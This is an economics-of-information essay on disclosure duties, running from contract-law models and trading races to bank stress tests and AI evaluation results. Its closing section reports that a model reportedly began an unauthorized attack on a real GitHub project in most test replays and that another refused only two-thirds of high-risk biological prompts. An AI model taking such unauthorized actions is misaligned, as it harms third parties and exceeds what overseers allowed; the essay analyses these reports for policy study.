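The study is better evidence about Kronman's test than about the distinction between productive and redistributive information. Its variables for the type of information record whether a fact was intrinsic, a personal opinion or intention, a latent defect, a physical danger or a correction of something said earlier, but not whether anyone could have used the fact to increase total wealth. Decided cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because parties tend to settle when the answer is clear. And if costly searches are as rare in the case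 law as Craswell says, the study has limited power to detect how courts treat them.

So courts do not openly follow the economic distinction, and the statistics give little reason to think that they tacitly follow Kronman's version of it. Their decisions agree with the economists mainly on hidden defects, where a fairness theorist would usually reach the same answer. The leading case on redistributive information still conflicts with the economists' view, because Marshall allowed Organ to keep the news to himself. Illustration 10 likewise allows a buyer to keep quiet about the minerals, regardless of how soon the owner would have learned of them anyway.

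## How does a duty to disclose change who bothers to find things out?

Disclosure rules affect whether people seek information. An owner who would have to reveal a bad test result may decide not to test, while an owner whose silence would look suspicious may pay for a test just to show that nothing is wrong. Kronman worried that a duty to disclose would stop buyers from searching. Economists have since studied sellers too and found that the duty can also make them test less, which is sometimes an improvement and sometimes seriously harmful.

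### How silence gives a seller away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that sellers who know the quality of their goods may end up revealing it even when the law lets them stay silent. Suppose an item is equally likely to be worth 40, 60, 80 or 100, and the seller knows which and can prove it for free. If buyers learned nothing from silence, they would pay a silent seller the average, 70. But a seller whose item is worth 80 or 100 would rather prove it than accept 70. Only sellers of items worth 40 or 60 would then stay silent, so buyers would pay them just 50, and the seller of an item worth 60 would prove its value too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until buyers assume that any silent seller has an item worth 40.

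A duty to disclose would be unnecessary if unraveling always happened, but unraveling depends on buyers being sure that the seller knows what the item is worth. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that it breaks down when the seller may not know. Suppose half of all sellers do not know what their item is worth and cannot prove their ignorance. Their items are worth 70 on average, which raises the average among silent sellers to about 63. An informed seller whose item is worth 40 or 60 therefore does better by keeping quiet. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, describe such sellers as riding on the coattails of those who do not know.

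Honest but ignorant sellers would like to prove that they are not hiding anything. Polinsky and Shavell assume that they can't, because a private auditor can confirm a test result but has no good way to confirm that a firm never ran a test. A government has a better chance of confirming this, since it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath.

### Testing to avoid suspicion

Buyers offer less for goods when the seller discloses nothing about them, so sellers have a reason to test even when nobody can use the result to make the goods more valuable. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, models this problem, distinguishing mere foreknowledge from information that can raise an item's value.

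In an invented example, an item is worth 100 if it is sound and 40 if it is faulty, and the two are equally likely. Sellers and buyers both know these odds. A test that costs 10 would show whether the item is faulty, but nobody can fix a fault. Buyers compete with one another, so they pay whatever they think the item is worth.

Suppose sellers may stay silent. If buyers expect every seller to test, they will assume that a silent seller has found a fault, and they will pay only 40. A seller who tests will get 100 half the time and 40 the other half. That averages 70, or 60 after paying for the test, which is more than the 40 an untested seller would get. So sellers test, as buyers expected.

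Sellers would all be better off if none of them tested, but they could not keep to such an agreement. If buyers paid 70 for untested items, a seller could test in secret, show a good result to get 100, and hide a bad one to get 70. That averages 85, or 75 after the cost of the test, so the seller gains 5 by testing. The gain rises to 20 when buyers expect everyone to test. Pavan and Tirole (2023), in *Exposure to the Unexpected, Duty of Disclosure, and Contract Design*, call the tendency to gather as much information as the other side expects "expectation conformity".

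A duty to disclose stops sellers from testing. Buyers now know that a silent seller has not tested, and they pay 70. A seller who tested would still receive 70 on average but would keep only 60 after paying 10 for the test. By not testing, each seller is 10 better off than before, and buyers lose nothing because they pay what the items are worth on average under either rule.

Now suppose that someone who knows about a fault can repair it for free, which raises the item's value from 40 to 70. Under the duty, a seller who tests will get 100 or 70, which averages 85, or 75 after paying for the test. That is more than the 70 that an untested item brings, so the seller tests. More generally, if the repair adds *r* to the value of a faulty item, testing raises the seller's average price by

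½ × 100 + ½ × (40 + *r*) − 70 = *r*/2

This is also the amount the test adds to total wealth. The seller tests only if *r* is more than 20, which is when the test is worth its cost, so the duty removes only the wasteful tests.

Shavell also concluded that sellers search too much when they have the right to stay silent, and that a duty to disclose is socially desirable for them. For buyers, he found that the right to silence may be necessary to get useful information at all. A seller who tests an item already owns it and receives any increase in its value through the price, whereas a buyer who has to disclose good news must pay the seller for that increase, as in the survey example.

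### How much depends on bargaining and enforcement

The seller in the example collects the full value of the test because buyers compete. The informed party in Shavell's model also collects the full value of its information, because it makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Schweizer (2013), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information as a Hold-up Problem*, showed that the results change when the two sides share the gains.

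Suppose the item is useless to the seller, and the seller and one buyer split its value evenly. The seller then gets 35 for an untested item and an average of 42.5 after a test that makes repair possible. Testing brings the seller 7.5 but costs 10, so the seller doesn't test, even though the test would have added 15 to total wealth. Schweizer found that, under a duty to disclose, people who must share the benefits of a search tend to search too little.

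Schweizer also found that a right to silence need not lead to too much searching. If the information concerns how much the searcher values the item, people search too little under either rule, but a right to silence brings them closer to the ideal. If it concerns how much the other party values the item, people search even less under a right to silence, so the duty works better. He concluded that whether the buyer or the seller searches may matter less than Shavell thought. In ordinary sales, though, buyers often learn what the item is worth to themselves, while sellers learn what it is worth to the other party. A mining company that surveys land learns what the land is worth to itself, while a homeowner who checks for termites before moving out mostly learns what the house is worth to the next owner.

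The duty also works only if buyers believe that sellers obey it. A buyer who suspects that silent sellers are hiding bad results won't pay 70 for an untested item. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, found that harsher penalties can backfire. In his model, a seller who breaks the duty may get caught and have to pay damages. As the damages or the chance of getting caught increase, the seller discloses less often. One possible reason is that buyers who expect compensation for any hidden bad news will pay a silent seller more.

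### When owners already suspect something

Shavell assumed that sellers and buyers know equally little before anyone investigates, but owners usually know more. In *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) give the example of a woman who has lived in a house for ten years and suspects that there is water beneath the foundations. A surveyor could tell her for certain. The owner could then build offices on the land if it is dry or prevent further damage if it is wet.

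Suppose nine in ten owners are confident because they know their item has a 90 percent chance of being sound. The tenth is worried, having noticed problems, and knows the chance is only 10 percent. Buyers can't tell these owners apart. The test still costs 10, and a buyer who learns of a fault can still repair it to raise the value from 40 to 70. Testing a confident owner's item adds only 3 on average, because there is rarely anything to repair, while testing a worried owner's item adds 27. Ideally, then, only the worried owners would test.

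The duty to disclose does not bring this about. If buyers expect nobody to test, they will pay 89.2 for an untested item. After paying for a test, a confident owner would average 87 and a worried owner 63, so neither tests. But if buyers expect everybody to test, they will suspect that an untested item belongs to a worried owner and pay only 46, so both kinds of owner test. Nobody does the useful tests in the first case, and in the second there are nine wasteful tests for every useful one.

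Bar-Gill and Porat proved a more general version of this. When the point of investigating is to find and fix problems, the duty encourages the wrong owners to investigate. Confident owners do so to distinguish themselves from worried ones, while the most worried owners avoid investigating in the hope that buyers will take them for confident ones. When the point is to find opportunities, such as dry ground for offices, the owners who should investigate do, but so do some who should not.

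In their basic model, the duty still does better than a right to silence. The right to silence leads to even more investigation, but sellers who find water keep it to themselves, so the new owner can't fix the problem and the money spent on the survey is wasted. But they found that several realistic changes to the model can make the right to silence better. Some owners may have unusually high investigation costs, which gives others an excuse for not investigating, and the right to silence counteracts this. A buyer may take silence as a warning and treat the whole house for termites without knowing whether there are any. Or the seller may fix the problem while still living there, so the survey is useful even if the buyer never hears about it.

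They also proposed a compromise, in which the seller may stay silent during negotiations but must reveal everything once the contract is signed. Under this rule, the Schlemeyers could have sold their apartment house at the full price, but would then have had to tell the Obdes about the unfinished termite treatment. When the information is useful for repairs, this rule is always more efficient in the basic model than a right to silence, and sometimes more efficient than an ordinary duty to disclose. It is harder to defend as fair, because the buyers would learn they had overpaid only when it was too late to back out. The law would also have to stop them from quickly selling the building to someone else on the same terms.

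A right to silence is hard to maintain because a buyer can ask whether the seller investigated and found anything bad. Bar-Gill and Porat point out that if the seller has to answer truthfully, the right to silence turns into a duty to disclose. They conclude that the right would have to include permission to lie in answer, which is further than Marshall was willing to go in *Laidlaw*.

### Buyers who hide among other buyers

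A question of this kind is one way to change the rule that would otherwise apply. Most disclosure rules in contract law are defaults, so the parties can agree to something else. *The Value of Silence* (Dari-Mattiacci, Onderstal and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when changing the default has a cost. In its model, the seller does not know whether an item is ordinary or a "gem" with hidden qualities. Most buyers can't tell either, but a few are experts who can find out at a cost.

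In an invented example that fits the model's assumptions, one item in ten is a gem and one buyer in ten is an expert.

| Who has the item | Value if ordinary | Value if a gem |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | 0 | 120 |
| Ordinary buyer | 50 | 120 |
| Expert who has not investigated | 30 | 120 |
| Expert who has investigated | 30 | 200 |

Only an expert who has recognized a gem can put it to its best use, so investigating adds 80 to the value of one item in ten, or 8 per item on average. Ordinary buyers will pay up to 57 for an item of unknown quality. Since most buyers are ordinary, the seller asks 57 from anyone who seems to know nothing.

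If disclosure is the default, an expert who finds a gem must tell the seller, who then asks for 200. The expert could ask the seller to waive the duty, as sophisticated investors sometimes do with agreements called "big boy letters." But only someone who had found a gem would want a waiver, so asking for one reveals the find. Experts therefore gain nothing from investigating and don't do it. Without investigating, they value an item at only 39, so they won't buy at 57 either, and only ordinary buyers trade.

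If buyers may stay silent by default, an expert who finds a gem says nothing, so the seller can't tell the expert from an ordinary buyer and charges both 57. The expert makes 143 on one item in ten and will therefore spend up to 14.3 to investigate each item. Of that 14.3, 8 is new value and 6.3 is a transfer from sellers who sell gems for 57 without knowing what they are.

When buyers may stay silent, experts who find that an item is ordinary can also trade. Suppose it costs a buyer 20 to put a statement about quality into the contract. An expert can pay the 20 to state that the item is ordinary, then buy it for 10. An expert who had found a gem would not risk making the same statement, because a false one would lead to heavy damages for fraud. Allowing silence leads to more trade because it gives experts a reason to investigate, and those who find an ordinary item can prove that they are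 not hiding a gem.

Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues also expect experts who have not investigated to pay for a statement that they know nothing, and to buy at 19. This part of the argument seems weaker, because an ordinary buyer also knows nothing and could truthfully say so, paying 39 in total instead of 57. They assume that the cost of changing the default is high enough to prevent this, but in their model the seller lowers the price by the same amount, so it is hard to see what would stop ordinary buyers. If the seller then stops offering the lower price, the experts who have not investigated will leave the market. Experts who have found a gem can still hide, and those who have found an ordinary item can still trade.

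Neither default leads to the right amount of investigation. Experts should investigate whenever it costs less than 8, but they never do under the disclosure default, and they do at any cost up to 14.3 when buyers may stay silent. Suppose it costs every expert 12. If buyers may stay silent, each expert spends 12 to create 8 in value, but the extra trade in ordinary items adds 9 on average, which more than makes up for the loss of 4. If a contract statement cost 30 instead of 20, experts would no longer buy ordinary items, only the loss would remain, and the disclosure default would be better. That default works best when many experts would investigate mainly for the transfer and changing the rule costs too much for the others to prove what they have found.

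Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues think a default of silence is generally better if changing it is moderately expensive. If changing the default were free, the choice of default would not matter, and if it were prohibitively expensive, nobody could signal anything by changing it. They support Kronman's view that informed buyers should usually be able to stay silent, but show that his argument does not establish this in every case.

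### Product risks and deliberate ignorance

The person who pays for an investigation often cannot collect its full value, and a duty to disclose may then stop tests that society needs. Polinsky and Shavell examined this problem for companies whose products may harm consumers. In their model, each company makes a different product and can pay to find out how much harm that product will cause. The company can prove the result, but consumers cannot see whether it has tested. They first assume that companies do not have to pay for any harm.

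If companies may stay silent, they reveal a result only when it is better than what consumers would otherwise assume. Consumers therefore suspect that some silent companies are hiding bad results, and they expect more harm from an untested product than they would if every silent company had no result to report. Testing is then more valuable to a company than under a duty to disclose, because the company can hide a bad result and loses sales if it doesn't test.

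In the seller example, where the seller collected the full value of the test, this extra testing was a waste. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, companies charge every customer the same price, so customers who value the product highly keep some of the benefit. When the demand curve is a straight line, a company with a duty to disclose collects exactly half of a test's value to society. It will therefore often test too little, and a right to silence can partly correct this.

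They give two numerical examples. In both, nine consumers in ten value the product at 5, and the tenth values it at 7. The product costs nothing to make and causes harm of either 4 or 6, and the examples differ only in the probability that the harm is 4. Testing costs half of all companies 0.2 and the other half 1. Welfare is per consumer, after subtracting harm and the cost of tests.

| | Safer product (80% chance that harm is 4) | Riskier product (25% chance that harm is 4) |
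|---|---|---|
| Company's gain from testing, duty to disclose | 0.22 | 0.175 |
| Company's gain from testing, right to silence | 0.53 | 0.218 |
| Who tests, duty to disclose | Companies with cheap tests | Nobody |
| Who tests, right to silence | Companies with cheap tests | Companies with cheap tests |
| Welfare, duty to disclose | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Welfare, right to silence | 0.70 | 0.163 |

With the safer product, the duty to disclose is clearly better. The same companies test under both rules, so a right to silence only lets them hide bad results. Most consumers then buy a product they value at only 5 that does them 6 in harm.

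With the riskier product, consumers who know nothing expect harm of 5.5, so only those who value the product at 7 will buy it. A good test result would persuade everyone else to buy. Testing adds 0.225 to welfare, slightly more than the 0.2 it costs the companies with cheap tests. But if they have to publish whatever they find, they gain only 0.175 from testing, so they don't test. If they may hide a bad result, they gain 0.218 and do test. A quarter of them get a good result and publish it, and the improvement in sales outweighs the cost of testing.

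A duty to reveal harmful findings can therefore leave the public with less information, since a company that doesn't look has nothing to report. The examples show only that this can happen. In the second example, the benefit of silence is very small, and Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple rule for when each regime is better. They also left out an important reason to test: a company may be able to fix what it finds. In the seller example, this was enough to make testing worthwhile even under a duty to disclose. Companies are most tempted to stay ignorant when a bad result would reduce sales and they could do little about the problem.

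### Making companies test, or making them pay

The most direct response is to require the tests as well. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a government that could control testing perfectly should also require companies to disclose the results, because the duty could then no longer discourage testing. But regulators don't know which tests are worth doing. In the riskier example, making every company test would cost an average of 0.6 per consumer and add only 0.225 to welfare.

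A list of required tests also leaves out whatever nobody thought to include. American rules require bicycle makers to test the brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and don't require tests of how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers have to test how a mattress withstands a flame for 30 minutes, but not for longer, and don't have to find out whether the smoke is toxic. A company can pass every required test and still avoid learning about the remaining risks, and a law that listed tests for AI models could leave similar gaps.

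Another approach is strict liability, under which a company must compensate injured customers however careful it was. Customers then have no reason to consider the risk when deciding what to buy, so in Polinsky and Shavell's model it makes no difference whether the company has to disclose. The company will charge more for a product it knows is dangerous, which discourages people from buying it even if they never learn why it costs more.

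Strict liability also solves the problem of owners who already suspect something. Suppose a buyer who later discovers a fault can get back everything paid above 40. On average, a confident owner ends up with 94 without testing and 87 after a test, while a worried owner ends up with 46 without testing and 63 after a test. Only the worried owners test, which is the ideal result that the duty to disclose could not produce. Bar-Gill and Porat showed that this holds generally in their model.

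They were still reluctant to recommend it, because it forces every seller to provide a broad warranty, even against problems that no investigation could have found, and prevents the parties from dividing the risk differently. Strict liability also gives customers less reason to be careful. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that the company should not have to pay if the customer was careless. The company would then want to warn customers about avoidable dangers, since those who know how to use a product safely suffer less of the harm the company has to pay for. All of this assumes that the company can afford to compensate everyone it injures.

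Negligence rules do less to solve the problem. If a company is liable only for carelessness in making the product, it can avoid liability by taking proper care, and it then has the same reasons as before to avoid testing or to hide the results. A court could instead ask whether the company was careless in failing to investigate. Some courts already do something similar. In 1990 a federal court in New York held that someone who sold a used car with a false odometer reading could be liable if he reasonably should have known that it was wrong. In theory, Bar-Gill and Porat write, such a rule could also produce exactly the right amount of investigation. But to decide whether a test was worth its cost, a court would have to know how strongly the seller suspected a problem, and usually only the seller knows that.

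## What do financial markets show about races for information and forced disclosure?

Stock exchanges come fairly close to the conditions in Hirshleifer's corn model. People trade claims on the future all day, and the first to hear news can profit at the expense of others. Computers also record every order, so researchers can estimate how much traders stand to gain from being first.

### Races measured in millionths of a second

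A firm that offers shares for sale posts a price on the exchange, and the offer stands until somebody accepts it or the firm cancels it. Suppose the price is 10.00 when a closely related contract jumps in Chicago, making the share worth 10.02. Other firms rush to buy at 10.00, while the firm that posted the offer rushes to cancel. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so the posting firm loses 0.02 per share to the fastest buyer unless its cancellation arrives first.

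Ordinary market data leave out the losers of these races, because a failed order never changes the list of offers. To include them, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, used every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the replies sent to traders who were too late. Their data contain about 2.2 billion messages, covering the shares of Britain's 350 largest listed companies on 43 trading days in 2015.

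They counted a group of messages as a race if it met four conditions. At least two participants had to act on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market. At least one had to be trying to trade, while the others could be trying to trade or cancel. Some of these attempts had to succeed and others had to fail. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first. This window was usually about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second), and never more than 500.

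The average share among the 100 largest companies had about one race a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. All the races in one share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds per trading day, yet they accounted for about 22 percent of trading volume. The average race was worth only about £2, and six firms won 82 percent of all races.

These small prizes add up to about £60 million a year in Britain. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolated this to roughly $5 billion a year for stock markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they defined a race. They assumed that other exchanges resemble London's and left out bonds, currencies and futures.

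Being a few microseconds early is about as close to pure foreknowledge as a real market gets. The Chicago price is public, everyone who matters will have it almost at once, and nobody can build or plant anything in the meantime. (The foreknowledge is imperfect, since about a fifth of races left the winner with a loss a second later.)

The $5 billion is the size of the prize, not the social loss. Whatever the winners keep as profit is a transfer from other investors, and only what firms spend on being faster is wasted. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) gives the example of a new cable between New York and Chicago, which cost about $300 million and saved three thousandths of a second. Microwave links soon made it obsolete. In the paper's model, according to the Richmond Fed's *Research Spotlight*, competition uses up the firms' net gains and investors bear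 the cost. Six firms win most of the races in London, so some of the prize may well remain as profit.

Investors pay for these races because firms that post prices expect to lose some of them and widen the gap between their buying and selling prices to cover the losses. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would reduce this cost of trading by 17 percent.

A duty to disclose would not help, because the news is already public. In the corn model, nobody profits from news that everybody hears at the same moment, but on a real exchange the trader whose order arrives first still can. Budish and colleagues therefore proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short period, such as a second, and then execute them together at a single price. A lead of ten microseconds would then rarely matter, and traders would have to compete by offering better prices.

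Most exchanges still process orders continuously, and the leads have shrunk further. Mosaic Finance, a French trading firm, has accused rivals of sending malformed data to Eurex, a German derivatives exchange, to start an order before they had fully received the news they were reacting to. According to Global Trading's *Eurex's frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say*, Mosaic's lab tests suggested a gain of up to 6.4 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and the firm said the practice may have cost other traders up to €100 million. Eurex denied that anyone was doing what Mosaic described. It announced tighter limits on data traffic from 20 April 2026 but called them a routine improvement.

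Fast traders may also discourage more useful research. Stiglitz's *Tapping the Brakes* (2014) questioned whether faster markets are better for the economy. In a passage quoted in *Joseph Stiglitz on high frequency* (2015), he argued that algorithms can extract information from other people's trades, and that some of the algorithms' profits come from people who paid to learn about the real economy. If those people earn less, they will do less research, and prices will become less informative.

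### Company reports and duplicated research

Slower research can be wasteful too. Suppose twenty investment funds each spend $1 million estimating a retailer's sales before the company reports them, perhaps by counting cars outside its shops. The funds with better estimates profit at the expense of the others, but together they have spent $20 million to learn a number the retailer already has. If the retailer can publish the figure for $200,000, announcing it early saves $19.8 million.

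The law professor John Coffee made this kind of argument for mandatory corporate disclosure in 1984. The duty is also unlikely to discourage anyone from collecting the information, since a retailer needs sales figures to run its shops and so acquires them "casually," in Kronman's terms. But the retailer has less reason to publish them voluntarily than the savings would suggest, because competitors would read them too.

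The usual reply is that share prices guide investment. Stiglitz wrote in 1981 that if investors knew nothing about the merits of different companies, prices would be random and the stock market could not direct money to where it is most useful. If a fund discovers that the retailer's new shops are failing, it will sell its shares in the retailer. The price falls, and the retailer finds it harder to raise money for fifty more shops. The fund has taken money from whoever bought its shares, but it has also helped to prevent a bad investment, so its discovery is mixed information.

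Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2021), in *Informed Trading and Its Regulation*, describe the same trade-off. Informed trading makes prices more accurate, which improves the allocation of capital, but it makes trading more expensive for everyone else. They apply this analysis to traders who interpret public news cleverly, traders who react quickly to announcements, and traders with confidential information from inside a company. The benefit to investment plausibly depends on how long the price would otherwise have stayed wrong. Correcting a price a year earlier can stop a company from building a factory, but a microsecond is too short to affect that decision.

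Disclosure does not make research unnecessary. Goshen and Parchomovsky (2006) see disclosure duties as a way to help professional investors by reducing the cost of searching for and gathering information. Once the retailer publishes its sales, analysts can stop counting cars and try to work out whether its strategy will succeed, which the company itself may not know. Total spending on research may not fall, because cheaper information may lead more funds to look for something the others have missed.

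Current theory does not give a general answer to whether traders do too much research or too little. *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices* (Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives, 2026) models traders who pay for imprecise information about an asset and then state how much they will buy at each price. When they trade on this information, the price becomes more accurate and helps others decide how much to buy. Nobody pays them for this, so they have too little reason to do research. But errors in their information also move the price, which leaves others holding too much or too little of the asset. Traders ignore this harm, which gives them too much reason to do research.

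How traders respond to the price shows the balance. If they buy less as it rises, the errors do more harm, and the best policy taxes research. If they buy more, because they take a high price as a sign that others have good news, the best policy subsidizes research. A government that cannot verify how much traders spend on research can instead vary the tax on each trade with the total volume of trading. In this model, the best rate is zero for the simple tax on transaction value that critics of speculation often propose.

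The model does not include companies that look at share prices before deciding what to build. Including them would probably strengthen the case for research.

### Insider trading

Henry Manne, a law professor, argued in 1966 that company insiders should generally be free to trade on what they know, because their trades move prices toward the shares' true value sooner. Critics answer that insiders take money from other traders, who then demand better terms before they will trade with anyone.

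How much information insider trading adds to prices depends on when the public would otherwise have learned it. Suppose a manager learns on Monday that a product has failed, and the company will announce it on Friday. The manager sells shares for 50 that will be worth 30 after the announcement, so the buyers lose 20 per share. The manager's selling may make the price fall a little earlier, but few people will invest differently because of those four days. Like Organ's profit on the tobacco, the manager's gain is almost entirely a transfer.

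If the company was going to hide the failure for two years, investors who would otherwise have lent it money might take the manager's sales as a warning. But an announcement would warn them sooner and more clearly, and a manager who can profit from a secret has a reason to keep it. Manne's argument is therefore strongest when the company has a good reason not to publish the information.

In November 1963 the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled a very promising hole near Timmins, Ontario, and kept the result secret while it bought the surrounding land. Meanwhile, several of its officers and employees bought its shares. In 1968 a US federal appeals court held that people with important inside information must either disclose it to investors or refrain from trading, but accepted that the company had a valid business reason to delay disclosure.

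The economic distinction supports both parts of the decision. Secrecy let the company earn a return on its search for ore, while the employees' share purchases mostly moved wealth from the people who sold to them. Manne would have said that trading profits are a good way to reward employees who make discoveries. But employees can profit just as easily by selling before bad news, so those who cause a failure can earn the same reward.

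### When an announcement destroys insurance

Public news can leave everyone worse off if it arrives before they have insured one another. Suppose there are two farmers. In a wet year one harvests 100 and the other gets nothing, and in a dry year the reverse happens. Wet and dry years are equally likely. Before the season starts, the farmers can agree to split the total harvest equally, so that each is sure of 50.

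If a perfect forecast comes out before they sign, the farmer who will harvest 100 has no reason to share, and the other has nothing to offer in return. Their combined harvest is still 100, but each has gone from a certain 50 to an even chance of 100 or nothing. If their satisfaction equals the square root of what they eat, it falls from 7.07 to an average of 5, which is what each would get from a certain 25.

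Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. It does not arise in the corn model, where everybody has the same endowment. A forecast published after the farmers sign does no harm, but an early one would have to help the unlucky farmer save more than about 17 units to make up for the lost insurance.

### Bank stress tests

Regulators face this problem when they run stress tests, which estimate how much each bank would lose in a severe recession. In *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (2018), Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner model what a regulator should publish when banks can protect themselves against losses by selling risky assets for a guaranteed sum.

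In an invented example, half of all banks are strong and half are weak, and only the regulator knows which are which. Each bank needs 100 to survive. A strong bank's assets are worth 150 on average and a weak bank's are worth 60, but luck raises or lowers either figure by 30. Investors pay what they expect the assets to be worth. In a crisis, the only change is that a strong bank's assets are worth 120 on average.

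| What the regulator publishes | Banks that survive, normal times | Banks that survive, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 25% |
| Every result | 50% | 50% |
| A pass for all strong banks and half the weak ones | 75% | 75% |

In normal times, it works best to publish no results. Investors then pay 105 for any bank's assets, so every bank can sell and survive. Publishing every result ends this risk sharing because investors then pay only 60 for a weak bank's assets.

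In a crisis, investors who know nothing will pay only 90, which is too little to save any bank. Banks hold on to their assets, and only the strong banks that get lucky survive. Publishing every result allows all the strong banks to sell for 120. The regulator can do better by also passing half the weak banks without revealing which ones. The assets of passing banks are then worth exactly 100 on average. This does not deceive investors who know how the regulator awards passes, since on average they get what they pay for.

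Goldstein and Leitner likewise found that some disclosure is necessary when people think the banking industry is in bad shape, but can do harm when they think it is sound. This is hard to put into practice. Investors must trust the regulator not to pass a few more weak banks, because that would make every pass worth less than 100. Strong banks that know their own condition may also refuse to take part. In the example, a strong bank in normal times would survive anyway, so it would rather keep assets worth 150 than sell them for 105. If the strong banks drop out, investors will pay only 60, and silence no longer protects the weak ones. If weak banks can always sell at the average price, their managers also have less reason to keep them from becoming weak.

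In May 2009, during the financial crisis, American regulators published stress test results for each of the 19 largest banks, and confidence in the banks improved. This fits the prediction that disclosure helps in a crisis. But the government had also promised capital to any of them that could not raise enough privately, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from publishing the results.

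## Which AI evaluation results create value, and which only shift it?

Some AI evaluation results are more dangerous than a bank's failed stress test, which can frighten investors but cannot help anyone attack a hospital. Suppose a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level, finds that one of its safeguards fails. An attacker who hears about this can do damage that would not otherwise have happened. The victims usually lose more than the attacker gains, so the damage is a new harm rather than a transfer, and it counts against the social value of the information.

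We can classify a result by asking what users, governments, rival developers and attackers would each do differently if they learned it, and whether total value would rise, fall or stay the same.

| Result | Gain in the total | Transfer | New harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed safeguard | Users add their own checks, governments press for a repair, and rivals look for the same weakness | Customers move to rivals whose products are no safer | Attackers exploit the weakness before the developer repairs it |
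| Dangerous capability | Governments and users prepare defenses, and rivals check their own models | Rivals learn what the developer can now sell | Attackers learn what to try |
| Safety incident | Victims repair the damage, users and governments tighten controls, and rivals search for similar incidents | Embarrassment moves customers and investors to rivals with the same problem | Attackers copy the method, if they can learn it |
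| Flaw in a test environment | Rivals and governments that use the same test stop and fix it, and users discount its results | Business moves between testing contractors | Attackers exploit the flaw if it is still there |
| Evaluation method | Rivals and governments measure risks better, and users can compare models | Rivals save money that the developer had to spend | Rivals train models just to pass, and attackers learn what the test misses |
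| Safety technique | Rivals make their models safer, and users and governments can ask for the technique | Rivals get research for free | Attackers learn how to get around it |
| Benchmark score | Users choose a suitable model, and governments follow progress | Sales and investment move from rivals to the top scorer | Attackers learn which model is strongest |
| Capability of an unreleased model | Governments and users prepare before release | Rivals change their prices and launch dates | Attackers try to steal the model or strike before defenses improve |
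| How far AI speeds up the developer's research | Governments learn how long they have to prepare, and users can plan for faster change | Rivals and investors learn who is likely to pull ahead | Attackers learn whose research tools are worth stealing |

All nine results both create and shift value, in very different proportions that depend on how much detail the developer gives. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a weak safeguard against biological misuse. OpenAI's model refused 66 percent of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90 percent. Both OpenAI and a laboratory choosing a model for its staff can act on these figures. An attacker learns that this model is worth trying, but would learn far more from a list of the prompts that worked. Publishing the percentage therefore does mostly good, but publishing the list would do mostly harm until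 OpenAI had fixed the weakness.

An evaluation result that moves sales to a safer product creates some value as well as shifting it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed a cybersecurity test from one particular point. Its Mythos 5 model began an unauthorized attack in 83 percent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. A customer who switches models because of this result moves some revenue but also makes an accident less likely.

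Even a plain warning has little value if nobody has decided what to do about it. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on testing and safeguards, OpenAI treated three new models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. Outsiders can use such a classification to check whether a developer has taken the precautions it promised for that level, but the promises are often vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' safety policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and the median score was 18 percent. For serious steps such as pausing development, most of the policies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", so a regulator or investor who learned the test result would still not know what the developer was supposed to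 do about it.

Benchmark scores are closer to advertising. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning. According to *Life After Llama*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Spark 39.9 percent on it, behind models from Google and OpenAI. Meta reported 58 percent, using a different mode of the same model. A buyer who sees only the higher figure may choose Muse Spark for no good reason, which moves a sale without improving anything. Explaining the two modes would let buyers compare the models properly, so disclosing the method creates more value here than disclosing the score. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, had a similar problem when it tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The answer depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts.

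A measure of how far AI speeds up a developer's own research is valuable to both governments and competitors because it helps them predict the next model. A product launch reveals benchmark scores but not this measure. OpenAI said only that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The law firm Holland & Knight describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which developers might agree to limit the use of AI to improve AI. Enforcing such a limit would require measuring that use.

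### What even hostile countries might share

Rival countries, as well as rival companies, might share safety research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers what countries such as the United States and China could safely work on together, and identifies four risks. The research might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, or expose sensitive information, and the work itself might give someone an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

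Some safety techniques do badly on the first two criteria. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, makes models safer but also improves their performance. Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities do badly on the third, because they involve secrets about weapons. Bucknall and colleagues thought two areas were particularly suitable for cooperation: verification, which lets each side check what the other is doing, and shared protocols.

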